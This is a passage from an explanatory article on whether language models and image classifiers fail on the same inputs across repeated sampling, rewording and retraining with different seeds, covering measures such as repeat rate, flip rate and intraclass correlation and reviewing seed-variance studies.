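# Does a model fail on the same inputs each time? Failure sets under rewording, repeated sampling and retraining

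## What it means for failures to be stable

Large language models can give different answers to the same question. Researchers mostly measure them with benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, and report the share of questions a model gets right. A model's failures are stable if it gets the same questions wrong when someone reruns the test, rewords the questions, or retrains the model from scratch. They are unstable if it makes about the same number of errors but on different questions.

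Whether failures are stable matters to anyone deciding when to rely on a model. Someone who has seen a model fail at a task can avoid using it for that task if the failure is likely to recur. When failures vary between attempts, asking again may work, but an earlier correct answer is weaker evidence that the model will be right again. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model's failure on a simple question only weakly predicts its failure on questions with the same logic but different details.

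### Failure rates and the repeat rate

Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions twice and scores 80 both times. Each run has a failure set, which is the 20 questions the model got wrong in that run. The two sets could be identical, overlap in part, or have no questions in common, and the scores alone don't show which.

Each question has a failure rate f, the share of repeated runs, under stated conditions, in which the model gets it wrong. The model never fails a question with f = 0 and always fails one with f = 1. One run's failure set is a random draw in which each question appears with probability f. The expected number of failures in a run is the sum of f over all questions.

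The idea is older than language models. In the NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) asked how much safety a designer gains by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on the output. They assigned each input a probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it, and proved that the versions fail independently only if this probability is the same for almost every input. Real inputs differ in difficulty, so versions tend to fail together even when the teams had no contact.

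Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, restated the result as the chance that a second version fails on an input, given that the first one did. That chance is the average failure rate plus the variance of the failure rates divided by their average. For a test in which every question counts equally, the expression simplifies to what can be called the repeat rate:

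repeat rate = (sum of f²) ÷ (sum of f)

A question with failure rate f fails in both of two independent runs with probability f². Summed over all questions, f² gives the expected number that fail in both runs, and f gives the expected number that fail in the first. Dividing the first sum by the second gives the chance that a question failed in one run fails again in another.

Three imaginary models, each with 20 expected failures per run, show how far apart the answers can lie.

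In the fixed case, the model always fails the same 20 questions and never fails the other 80. Every run produces the same failure set, so the repeat rate is 1.

In the even case, each of the 100 questions fails a fifth of the time. The sum of f² is 100 × 0.04 = 4, so about four of the 20 questions that failed in the first run fail again, and the repeat rate is 0.2. Another common measure, the Jaccard overlap, divides the number of questions in both failure sets by the number in either. Here it is 4/36, or about 0.11.

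In the mixed case, 10 questions always fail and 20 fail half the time. In a typical run, the first 10 all fail, along with about 10 of the other 20. In the next run, the first 10 fail again, along with about five of the others that failed before and about five that passed. Fifteen of the 20 failures repeat, so the repeat rate is 0.75. Across both runs, 25 different questions fail, so the Jaccard overlap is 15 out of 25, or 0.6.

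The repeat rate cannot fall below the average failure rate, and equals it only when all questions are equally hard. The repeat rate is therefore hard to interpret without the failure rate. A repeat rate of 0.2 is the chance level for a model that fails 20 questions in 100, but ten times the chance level for a model that fails two in 100.

All three models have the same expected accuracy, 80 percent, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of accuracy scores for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The scores do not show whether an agent fails predictably on particular tasks or at random at the same rate. The problem also occurs with real data. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of statistical guidance from the US standards institute, describes two groups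 of questions on which a set of models averaged roughly 83 percent. One group was word problems about small tables, and the other was logical arguments to judge valid or invalid. The models were more consistent on each single table question, but the table questions differed more from one another, so the table problems are closer to the fixed case and the logic problems are closer to the even one.

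Running the whole test many times would distinguish the three imaginary models, because their scores vary by different amounts. The standard deviation is zero in the fixed case, about 2.2 points in the mixed case and 4 points in the even case. But Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns that estimating this variation from a few total scores can be quite inaccurate, and that using the results for each question gives a much better estimate.

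This arithmetic assumes that runs are independent draws once f is fixed. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use the same model for programming problems. They note that the assumption would not hold if a provider stored an earlier answer and served it again, which would make failures look more stable than they are, or if the provider changed its service between runs.

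### What can change between two runs

A failure rate has a meaning only when one says what varies from run to run. The possible changes reach different people.

The training seed is the random number that fixes a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Two models trained by the same recipe with different seeds are, in effect, two of Eckhardt and Lee's program versions. Only developers see this variation, since users all receive the same finished model. Users instead see an old version replaced by a new one, usually with more changed than the seed. The harm to watch for in these updates is the negative flip, an input that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. If an update fixes the answers to 12 questions and breaks 7 others, the score rises by five points, but users who relied on those 7 answers are worse off.

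A model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and the software draws one at random, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable piece. Developers who call a model from their own programs can often choose the temperature, but people typing into a chat window generally can't.

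Even at temperature zero the answer can change, because computers round as they add, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process many people's requests in batches, and the make-up of the batch can alter the order of the additions. In *Instability Floors*, a study of AI agents in medicine, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that attributes part of the remaining variation to this cause. When two continuations are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice.

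Users make the remaining changes themselves, mostly without noticing. They word a question in their own way, lay it out as a list or a paragraph, ask for a letter or a sentence in reply, and put it after whatever else the conversation already contains. A strict paraphrase keeps both the meaning and the correct answer. *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a 2026 tutorial on using models as raters, usefully treats a rewording that adds a criterion as a different instrument, so a changed result under it is not a sign of instability. The same applies to a near copy of a question, since its correct answer may differ.

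For agents, *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) adds more sources of variation: slow or unavailable outside services, the rules for retrying after an error, and the scoring program, which may accept one form of a correct answer and reject another. Some of a model's apparent inconsistency can therefore come from the test.

An input's failure rate, f, depends on whether the researcher varies the wording, the sampling or the training seed. If half of all retrained copies of a model always fail a question and the other half never do, f is 0.5 across training seeds but either 0 or 1 for any one copy. Asking one copy the question repeatedly would never reveal that another copy could give the opposite result.

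### Other measures in use

A flip is a change between correct and incorrect on the same question under two conditions. In the even case, two runs differ on about 32 of the 100 questions, with about 16 flips in each direction. Not all studies count flips this way, so the same model can have quite different "flip rates" in different studies. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) counts any change in the chosen answer, including a move from one wrong option to another. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the questions a model got right in their original wording and measures how often the majority answer across paraphrases is wrong.

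The 32 flips in the even case occurred although nothing had changed. Apparent change of this kind, which comes from limited sampling, is called the noise floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues give an exact formula for it. If a question with failure rate f is asked twice, the expected flip rate is 2f(1 − f), which is 0.5 when the model fails half the time and 0 when it always or never fails. A floor of 0 therefore doesn't show that the model performs well, since it may be wrong every time.

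They also derive how much a real effect adds to the flip rate. The expected flip rate between two conditions is the average of their two noise floors plus the square of the change in f, so a change of 0.1 adds only 0.01. If a question has f = 0.5 and a new wording raises f to 0.6, the expected flip rate between the wordings is 50 percent, the same as between repeated runs of the old wording. The direction of the flips is more informative, because 30 percent of paired answers go from right to wrong and 20 percent go from wrong to right. A flip count within the noise floor therefore does not show that a change is harmless.

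Researchers can measure a noise floor by rerunning the same prompt or by rewording it without changing its meaning. Yang and colleagues argue that a researcher who edits one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, should compare the result with a rewording as well as a rerun, because any edit also changes the wording. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, likewise measure the two floors separately.

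Two further measures describe what happens over several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a question the model gets wrong half the time, pass@4 is about 94 percent and pass^4 about 6 percent. Kelly and colleagues estimate both from six recorded answers by considering a random draw of four. If five of the six answers are correct, every draw contains a correct answer, so pass@4 is 100 percent. Only 5 of the 15 possible draws leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 33 percent.

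The intraclass correlation measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). For repeated runs, the group is the set of answers to one question, and the correlation equals the variance between questions divided by the total variance. It can also be calculated by subtracting the average failure rate from the repeat rate and dividing the result by the average success rate. In the mixed case that gives (0.75 − 0.2) ÷ 0.8, or about 0.69. Mustahsan and colleagues contrast two evaluations that both show 73 percent accuracy, one with an intraclass correlation of 0.66 and one with 0.30. By the same formula, about 75 percent of failures would repeat in the first evaluation and about 49 percent in the second.

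Mustahsan and colleagues acknowledge that a low intraclass correlation needs careful interpretation. It can mean that the agent is erratic, or only that the questions are all about equally hard. A model that fails each question one time in a hundred has an intraclass correlation of zero but is still very dependable.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a repeated mistake. When answers are scored as either right or wrong and the error measure is squared error, it equals one minus the repeat rate.

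| | Fixed: 20 always fail | Even: 100 fail a fifth of the time | Mixed: 10 always fail, 20 fail half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Failures shared by two runs | 20 | 4 | 15 |
| Repeat rate | 1 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Jaccard overlap | 1 | 0.11 | 0.6 |
| Flips between two runs | 0 | 32 | 10 |
| Pass@4 | 80% | 99.8% | 89% |
| Pass^4 | 80% | 41% | 71% |
| Intraclass correlation | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
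| Error-incoherence | 0 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

### Separating questions, wordings and repeated answers

Variance measures how much a set of results varies, and statisticians can split it by source. For right-or-wrong answers with an average failure rate of 0.2, the total variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In the mixed case, 0.11 of this comes from differences between questions, because some always fail, some fail half the time, and most never fail. The other 0.05 comes from variation within the 20 questions that fail half the time. Wang calls the first part data variance and the second prediction variance.

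If the wording also changes, the variation within questions can have two sources. Some of it may arise because the model tends to succeed on one wording of a question and fail on another. The rest comes from differences between repeated answers to the same wording. *When Stability Fails*, a 2026 paper on models in scientific work, treats the two as separate properties, internal stability and cross-prompt consistency.

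Many studies collect only one answer per wording, so they cannot distinguish failures that depend on the wording from failures that vary between runs of the same wording. Suppose a researcher rewords one of the uncertain questions in the mixed case for every run. The model might always fail on half of all possible wordings and always succeed on the other half, or it might fail half the time on every wording. If the researcher draws ten wordings at random and collects one answer to each, both possibilities produce about five failures in no particular pattern, and another hundred wordings would not help. Asking each of the ten a second time would help, because all ten results would repeat under the first possibility but only about five would under the second.

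*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) also warns that, with single samples, sampling noise can be mistaken for an effect of the prompt. Avoiding this takes few extra runs. Zhou and colleagues point out that one run per problem is not enough to estimate the variance components, and they recommend a pilot of two or three.

Some researchers avoid the difficulty by switching sampling off. Faghih and colleagues, for example, take one deterministic answer to each paraphrase, so that differences between paraphrases come from the wording (leaving aside the server arithmetic). This is a sound way to show that wording matters, but it can exaggerate how much. Messing (2026) explains in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that temperature zero hides a model's uncertainty without removing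 it. Suppose a model choosing between two options gives the correct one a probability of 51 percent under one wording and 49 percent under another. At temperature zero, the model is always right on the first wording and always wrong on the second. With ordinary sampling, a user would hardly notice a difference.

One answer per wording is still enough to compare a model's average performance under two wordings. If switching from the first wording to the second produces clearly more right-to-wrong flips than wrong-to-right flips across many questions, the second wording makes the model worse on average. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the standard test for this is valid with a single answer in each condition, but the test cannot establish which questions depend on the wording.

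Messing's own model also distinguishes two effects of wording. A wording can make a model worse on all questions alike, or it can help on some and hurt on others. The second effect, an interaction between question and wording, can change which questions the model fails without changing its score. If a new instruction corrects five answers and makes five others wrong, accuracy stays at 80 even though ten questions change outcome. To measure the interaction separately, a researcher has to apply the same set of instructions to every question. If each question has its own paraphrases, the two effects can't be separated.

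### Scores, kinds of question and single questions

People who call a model's performance "stable" may mean that its score stays the same, that it fails on the same kinds of question, or that it fails on the same individual questions. If it fails on exactly the same questions every time, the score and the kinds of question are fixed too, but both can stay the same while the individual questions it fails on change.

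A model might take a test with 50 arithmetic questions and 50 history questions, failing each arithmetic question 40 percent of the time and never failing a history question. Each run then produces about 20 failures, all in arithmetic, so the score and the kind of failure are both stable. But the repeat rate is only 0.4, so two runs share only about 8 failures. A user can correctly conclude that the model is unreliable at arithmetic, but a single failure on a particular question doesn't show that the model can't answer it, because it has a 60 percent chance of succeeding on the next try.

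"Kind" can refer to the subject of the question, as in this example, or to how the model failed. Chen and colleagues sort failed attempts to use software tools by whether the model called the wrong function, supplied the wrong arguments, or produced output the software could not read. A model might fail in the same way on different tasks each time, or fail the same task in a different way each time.

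Which claim matters depends on how the model is used. Most people never ask a model a benchmark's own questions, so a stable pattern across kinds of question is more useful to them than a stable list of failed items, because only the pattern carries over to untested questions. But a company that sends a model the same prompt every morning needs to know f for that prompt, and the overall score or the average for similar prompts can't replace running it several times.

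## Training the same model again with a different seed

Training a model twice and changing only the seed usually produces two models of nearly equal accuracy. Comparing their errors shows how much of the failure set depends on chance events during training. The most detailed evidence comes from image classifiers, which take little enough compute to train thousands of times. A trained classifier also gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so any difference between two copies must come from training rather than sampling.

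### One image classifier, trained 60,000 times

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) describes training a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Jordan did 60,000 runs at each of four training lengths, measured in epochs (passes through the training data). The untrained networks in the 0-epoch runs were right about as often as chance.

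| Training length | Standard deviation of accuracy | Gap between best and worst run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 epochs | 1.87 points | 13.2 points |
| 4 epochs | 0.56 points | 6.6 points |
| 16 epochs | 0.19 points | 1.7 points |
| 64 epochs | 0.15 points | 1.4 points |

The 64-epoch networks averaged 94.42 percent accuracy on the 10,000 test images, and the luckiest seeds exceeded 95 percent. That gain is sizeable by the field's standards, since less than one point separated the two leading methods for most of the benchmark's history.

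To find out whether some seeds produce better networks than others, Jordan split the test images into two halves of 5,000 and scored every network on both. After short training, networks that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other. After 64 epochs, this relation almost disappeared. The quarter of networks that scored highest on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points, and the best network on the first half was no better than average on the second. Jordan estimates that with unlimited similar test images, the accuracy of the 64-epoch networks would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. Nearly all the variation in their scores therefore comes from the particular images in the test.

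This result conflicts with some common advice. *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) recommends tuning the seed like any other training setting, which usually means trying several and keeping the one that scores best on a validation set. For Jordan's fully trained classifier, the network chosen this way would do no better on new images than the others. Bethard also surveyed 85 language-processing papers and found 24 that used a single fixed seed. Such an experiment yields only one failure set, so it can't show how much that set would change with a different seed.

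To explain the pattern, Jordan proposes that each test image has its own probability of being classified correctly in any training run, and that errors on different images are independent. Among the 64-epoch networks, 36.2 percent classified image 776 correctly and 60.7 percent classified image 796 correctly. If errors on the two images are independent, about 22.0 percent of networks (0.362 × 0.607) should get both right. The observed share was 21.8 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

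Jordan then checked every pair of test images, almost 50 million, and found only five that departed from independence by more than two percentage points. This is slightly weaker evidence of independence than it seems, because most images almost never fail, which leaves most pairs little room to depart from it. The spread of total scores is a more demanding test, since even weak correlations between errors would add up over thousands of images. If each image failed independently at its measured rate, the standard deviation would be 0.145 points, and the observed value was 0.149. At 4 epochs the same calculation gives 0.22 points, but the observed value was 0.56, so errors on different images do tend to occur together in briefly trained networks.

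Errors are independent across images within a run, so a network that misses image 776 is no more likely than others to miss image 796. The same images can still fail in many runs, because each has its own failure rate. Image 776, for example, has about a 64 percent chance of failing in the next run. Someone who already knew every image's failure rate would learn almost nothing more about which images a new copy of the network would miss in one half of the test by watching it classify the other half.

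### How far two failure sets overlap

Jordan does not report how many failures two networks share, but the repeat rate follows from the published figures for the 64-epoch runs.

Let f be the fraction of training runs in which the network fails on a given image. When errors are independent, the variance of a network's accuracy equals the average of f(1 − f) over all images, divided by the number of images. The predicted standard deviation of 0.145 points is 0.00145 as a proportion. Squaring it and multiplying by the 10,000 images gives an average f(1 − f) of about 0.021. Subtracting that from the average failure rate of 1 − 0.9442, or about 0.056, leaves an average f² of about 0.035. Dividing this by the average failure rate gives a repeat rate of about 0.62, which is the chance that a second network fails on an image the first one failed on.

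Each network fails on about 558 images. Two networks share about 348 of these failures, and each has about 210 that the other does not. The Jaccard overlap is therefore 348 out of 768, or 0.45. If every image were equally hard, the repeat rate would be only 0.056, and two networks would share about 31 failures.

So most of the failures recur, far more than would by chance, but more than a third do not. A developer who retrained this classifier would find about 210 errors corrected and about 210 new ones, with no change in average quality.

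It makes little difference which part of the randomness the developer changes. Jordan's seed controls the starting weights, the order of the training images and random alterations to them, such as flipping. In 64-epoch runs, varying the starting weights alone produced as much spread in accuracy as varying all three. Jordan also multiplied one randomly chosen weight by 1.001 at the start of a 128-epoch run and kept everything else the same. The altered network disagreed with the original on 5.14 percent of test images, compared with 5.19 percent for networks trained with different seeds. Training magnifies tiny differences, so even a developer who keeps the seed fixed may get a different failure set if the computer rounds differently.

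### Why about half the failures recur

A repeat rate of 0.62 could be specific to this network. A more general result comes from comparing two networks' disagreement rate to each network's error rate.

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained pairs of classifiers on separate halves of a data set and found that the two agreed with each other about as often as each agreed with the correct answer. The pattern held approximately for image networks and for older methods such as decision trees. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the pattern nearly holds even when both networks learn from the same data and differ only in their seeds. In one experiment, networks with different starting weights were wrong on 33.7 percent of test images and disagreed with each other on 30.7 percent.

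Two networks that each make 100 errors could disagree on no images, if their errors are identical, or on as many as 200, if their errors don't overlap. In practice, they disagree on about 100.

When there are only two classes, the number of images on which two networks disagree determines the repeat rate, because they can disagree only where exactly one of them is wrong. If each network makes 100 errors and they share b of them, each has 100 − b errors of its own, so they disagree on 2 × (100 − b) images. If they disagree on 100 images, then b = 50, so half of one network's failures recur in the other.

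With more than two classes, the networks can also disagree when both are wrong, for instance if one labels a truck as a ship and the other labels it as a car. If this happens on 20 of the 100 images where they disagree, exactly one network is wrong on the other 80. Each network then has 40 errors of its own, and they share 60. At least half of the failures therefore recur, and possibly many more.

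The same reasoning gives a lower limit when disagreement and error are not quite equal:

repeat rate ≥ 1 − (disagreement rate ÷ twice the error rate)

The limit is 0.54 for two networks that Jiang and colleagues trained from different starting weights. When the two networks also learned from different images, they disagreed slightly more often than they erred, and the limit drops to 0.48.

Jiang and colleagues proved that disagreement equals error, on average over training runs, whenever the collection of retrained networks is calibrated. The collection is calibrated if, among all the images that 70 percent of the networks classify as cats, 70 percent are cats, and likewise for every other percentage and class.

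With two classes, the proof starts from the images that 70 percent of copies call a cat and 30 percent call a dog. Two randomly chosen copies disagree on such an image with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Calibration means that 70 percent of these images are cats and 30 percent are dogs. A randomly chosen copy is wrong with probability 0.3 on each cat and 0.7 on each dog, so the average error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 0.42. Disagreement and error are equal for any other split of the votes too, and therefore for the whole test.

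In this group, cats have f = 0.3 and dogs have f = 0.7. The average of f² is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. This is half the average failure rate of 0.42, so the repeat rate is one half.

Jordan provides a good test of this, although not in terms of repeated failures. Dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way gives 511 two-class tasks. Under calibration, the average of f(1 − f) should be half the error rate, which means that half the failures recur. Jordan used this to predict how much accuracy would vary between training runs on each task, and the predictions closely fitted the observed values (R² = 0.996). For problems with more classes, Jordan derived a limit on the variance, which implies that a calibrated collection has a repeat rate of at most 1 − 1/k with k classes. For ten classes the possible range is 0.5 to 0.9, and 0.62 is toward the lower end.

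In a perfectly calibrated collection of copies, an image that no copy calls a cat is not a cat. The same holds for every other label, so at least one copy gets each image right. Half or more of the failures can still recur from one run to the next.

Disagreement equals error over the test as a whole, but not on each image. In Nakkiran and Bansal's data, some images had more disagreement than error and others had more error than disagreement, and the two kinds roughly cancelled out. This doesn't fit a simple explanation they considered, in which every image is either easy, so that all networks get it right, or hard, so that they all guess at random. Disagreement would then match error on each image. A user therefore can't infer an image's failure rate from how often retrained copies disagree about it. In the example above, copies disagree 42 percent of the time on both the cats and the dogs,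 although they fail on the dogs more than twice as often.

### Where the rule fails

The rule depends on calibration, and it is hard to know when calibration holds. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that checking calibration on new data requires the correct answers, which someone using disagreement to estimate errors doesn't have. They also found that calibration gets worse on inputs where the networks disagree more, even when those inputs resemble the training data. Jiang and colleagues accept the first point and suggest that calibration is a reasonable assumption only when the test data resemble the training data.

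Results on other data are mixed. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one style of image and tested them on the others, using photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. With networks pretrained on a large general set of images, disagreement roughly matched error for most pairs of training and test styles. The exceptions were training on photographs and testing on cartoons or sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photographs.

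Jordan found that independence between errors also weakens on unfamiliar data. The experiment used 1,000 networks trained to classify ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10. The standard deviation of their estimated true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary test images, almost the same as for CIFAR-10, but 0.257 points on sketches of the same objects. At that spread, a group of 50 networks would typically include two whose true accuracy on sketches differs by more than a point, even though they are nearly equal on photographs.

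Unstable training has a similar effect. Jordan took two sizes of BERT, a language model from 2018, and fine-tuned (further trained) each one 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. The smaller model behaved much like the image classifiers, and the seeds that scored well by luck did almost no better than the others on new sentences. The larger model sometimes trained badly. Its estimated true accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, about ten times that of the smaller model. Bethard's advice to try several seeds is sound in such a case, because some of the resulting models really are worse than others.

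In both situations, a single repeat rate is less informative. When errors rise and fall together, two good copies may share most of their failures, while a bad copy also fails on hundreds of inputs that both good copies get right.

### Language models retrained from the start

Training a language model usually has at least two stages, pretraining on a large body of text and then fine-tuning, and a researcher can repeat either or both. In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) repeated both. They pretrained BERT models of five sizes with 10 seeds per size, then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times, which gave 50 finished models per size. The main task was MNLI, in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

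Two models of the second-largest size, which shared the same pretraining but had different fine-tuning seeds, gave different answers on about 8 percent of the questions, although their accuracy differed by only 0.1 points. Zhong and colleagues attribute such differences to underspecification, a term they take from D'Amour and colleagues (2020). It means that many solutions fit the training data equally well, so the data do not determine which one a training run will reach.

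The researchers split the average error at each model size into a part that repeats, a part that varies with the pretraining seed and a part that varies with the fine-tuning seed. The repeating part is the average of f², so dividing it by the average error gives the repeat rate. Adding the pretraining part to the numerator gives the repeat rate for copies that share one pretrained model.

| Model size | Average failure rate | Repeat rate, both stages repeated | Repeat rate, only fine-tuning repeated |
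|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | 25.6% | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Small | 23.2% | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Medium | 21.1% | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Base | 18.7% | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Large | 16.1% | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The repeat rate falls as the models grow because larger models have fewer persistent failures but are just as unpredictable on borderline questions. Between the smallest and the largest size, the repeating part of the error drops from 20.3 to 11.1 percentage points, while the part that varies between runs stays at about 5 points at every size. Borderline questions therefore make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

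Variation of this size makes it hard to tell whether a bigger model has become worse at a particular question. Zhong and colleagues compared one large model with one base model. The large model was wrong on 4.5 percent of the questions that the base model got right, and the reverse was true of 7 percent. Much of this is seed noise. To remove it, they mixed models of both sizes into two equal groups, measured how much the groups differed by chance, and subtracted this from the observed difference between sizes. After the correction, the largest models were still worse than the smallest on at least 4 percent of questions, and worse than the base models on at least 1.2 percent. Some of these questions had wrong or debatable official answers, but many did not, and the researchers read the rest without finding a pattern.

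### Equal scores and different rules

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained model 100 times on MNLI. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

The copies' failures were very stable on this ordinary test. All 100 copies answered the same 6,526 of the 9,815 questions correctly and missed the same 526. A copy made roughly 1,570 errors, about a third of them on questions that every copy missed. Two copies gave the same answer on 93.1 percent of questions on average. The lower limit derived earlier therefore puts the repeat rate at 0.78 or more, close to the 0.77 that follows from Zhong and colleagues' figures for models of the same size.

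These copies break the rule that disagreement equals error, since they disagree on about 7 percent of questions and are wrong on about 16 percent. Calibration would also rule out the 526 questions that all 100 copies missed. Shared pretraining explains some of this, but the table above suggests that it isn't the main cause, because repeating the pretraining as well lowers the repeat rate only slightly. The test itself is part of the explanation. McCoy and colleagues judged that some of the 526 questions have the wrong official answer, so a good model will appear to fail them every time. Others need counting or everyday knowledge, such as what it means to nod. A few were missed for no apparent reason, such as the one where the copies failed to see that "Clearly, yes" implies "Obviously, the answer is yes."

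The researchers then tested the same 100 copies on HANS, which they had designed to detect shortcuts. A model trained on MNLI can do well by assuming that one sentence implies another whenever the two share words. HANS includes pairs for which that assumption fails. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The copies' accuracy on such swaps ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent, and guessing would give 50 percent.

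This difference did not show up on the ordinary test. The copies were also fairly consistent on most of the HANS categories, but they varied widely on sentences where the shared-words shortcut gives the wrong answer. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the copies fall into two groups. One group uses sentence structure and does comparatively well, while the other treats a sentence as little more than a collection of words. The two groups' weights lie in separate regions, and moving from one region to the other means passing through weights that fit the training data worse.

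If a copy that relies on shared words misses one swapped sentence, it will probably miss the next, whereas a copy from the other group may get both right. The average failure rate over all 100 copies therefore describes neither group well. A user could find out which kind of copy they have by testing it on a few swapped sentences. With Jordan's classifier, by contrast, a user who has seen some of a network's errors can predict almost nothing about the rest.

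### More recent studies

In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on a range of language tasks. For every pair of seeds, they measured how often the two models gave the same answer and how often both were correct. On tasks with two possible answers, the first figure minus the second is the share of questions both models got wrong. Dividing that share by the average error gives the repeat rate.

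| Task | Standard deviation of accuracy | Average failure rate | Repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 0.24 points | 15.0% | 0.83 |
| WiC (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | 2.83 points | 31.6% | 0.67 |
| MultiRC (is a proposed answer about a passage correct?) | 12.21 points | 21.0% | 0.43 |
| COPA (which of two causes or effects is more plausible?) | 12.83 points | 26.8% | 0.40 |

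The same model and the same five seeds thus produce very different repeat rates across tasks, with higher rates where training was more stable. BoolQ accuracy hardly moved between seeds, and more than four-fifths of the failures recurred. On MultiRC and COPA, accuracy varied so widely that some of the five runs probably failed to learn the task properly, and a failed run misses many questions that the successful ones get right. The low repeat rates on these two tasks may therefore reflect failed training more than borderline questions. With only five seeds, one bad run also strongly affects the average.

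In both this study and that of McCoy and colleagues, the copies share one pretrained model. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) varied the seed in pretraining itself. They trained text-generating models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), with 10 seeds at each size. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and both had a sudden jump in training error.

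The individual answers were less consistent. The researchers measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training, kappa between seeds was about 0.5. If a question has four options and the models choose each about equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer roughly 62 percent of the time.

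Agreement was higher earlier in training, peaking at about 0.7 after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when the models were only starting to do better than guessing. Van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models at first rely mostly on how common each word is. That would explain the peak, since models following the same crude rule would make the same choices, including the same mistakes, until they learned more and began to differ.

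A kappa of 0.5 cannot be converted directly into a repeat rate, because kappa counts agreement on right answers as well as wrong ones, and it treats two models that choose different wrong options as disagreeing. These small models also did no better than guessing on several of the harder tests, so there is little reason to expect them to fail the same questions each time on those tests.

None of these studies retrains a frontier-scale model or repeats reinforcement learning with different seeds, although reinforcement learning now shapes much of what leading models do. The language models they compare have at most 410 million parameters. van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter models that another team trained with different seeds but has not released. The decline in the repeat rate from the smallest BERT to the largest might continue in much bigger models, or it might be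 specific to one model family and one task.

To measure the effect of the seed in a current chatbot, researchers would also need several answers to every question from each retrained copy, so that they could separate it from the effect of sampling.

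## Putting the identical question or task to a model again

Everyone who uses a finished model gets the same trained copy, so the training seed can't explain why its answers change between attempts. Sampling is the obvious cause, but the same prompt can still produce different answers after a developer turns sampling off by setting the temperature to zero.

### Why answers vary at temperature zero

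*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces the variation between repeated runs to the order in which servers add numbers.

Suppose a machine rounds every total to three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds a 4 to the 1,000 first, the total of 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real machines keep more digits, but Thinking Machines Lab still got 102 different totals when it added the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in shuffled orders.

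According to Thinking Machines Lab, the software fixes the order of the additions in advance when a language model generates text. The order therefore doesn't depend on which of the chip's many processors finishes first, though this is a common explanation for the changing order. Running the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gave exactly the same result every time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would return the same answers.

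But the number of requests in a batch varies with how busy the server is. When the batch is large, each processor can work through whole sums on its own. When it is small, some processors would have nothing to do, so the software splits a long sum among several processors and adds up their partial totals. The numbers in one user's sum are the same either way, but they go through a different sequence of roundings. Users can't see how busy the server is, so the result looks random to them.

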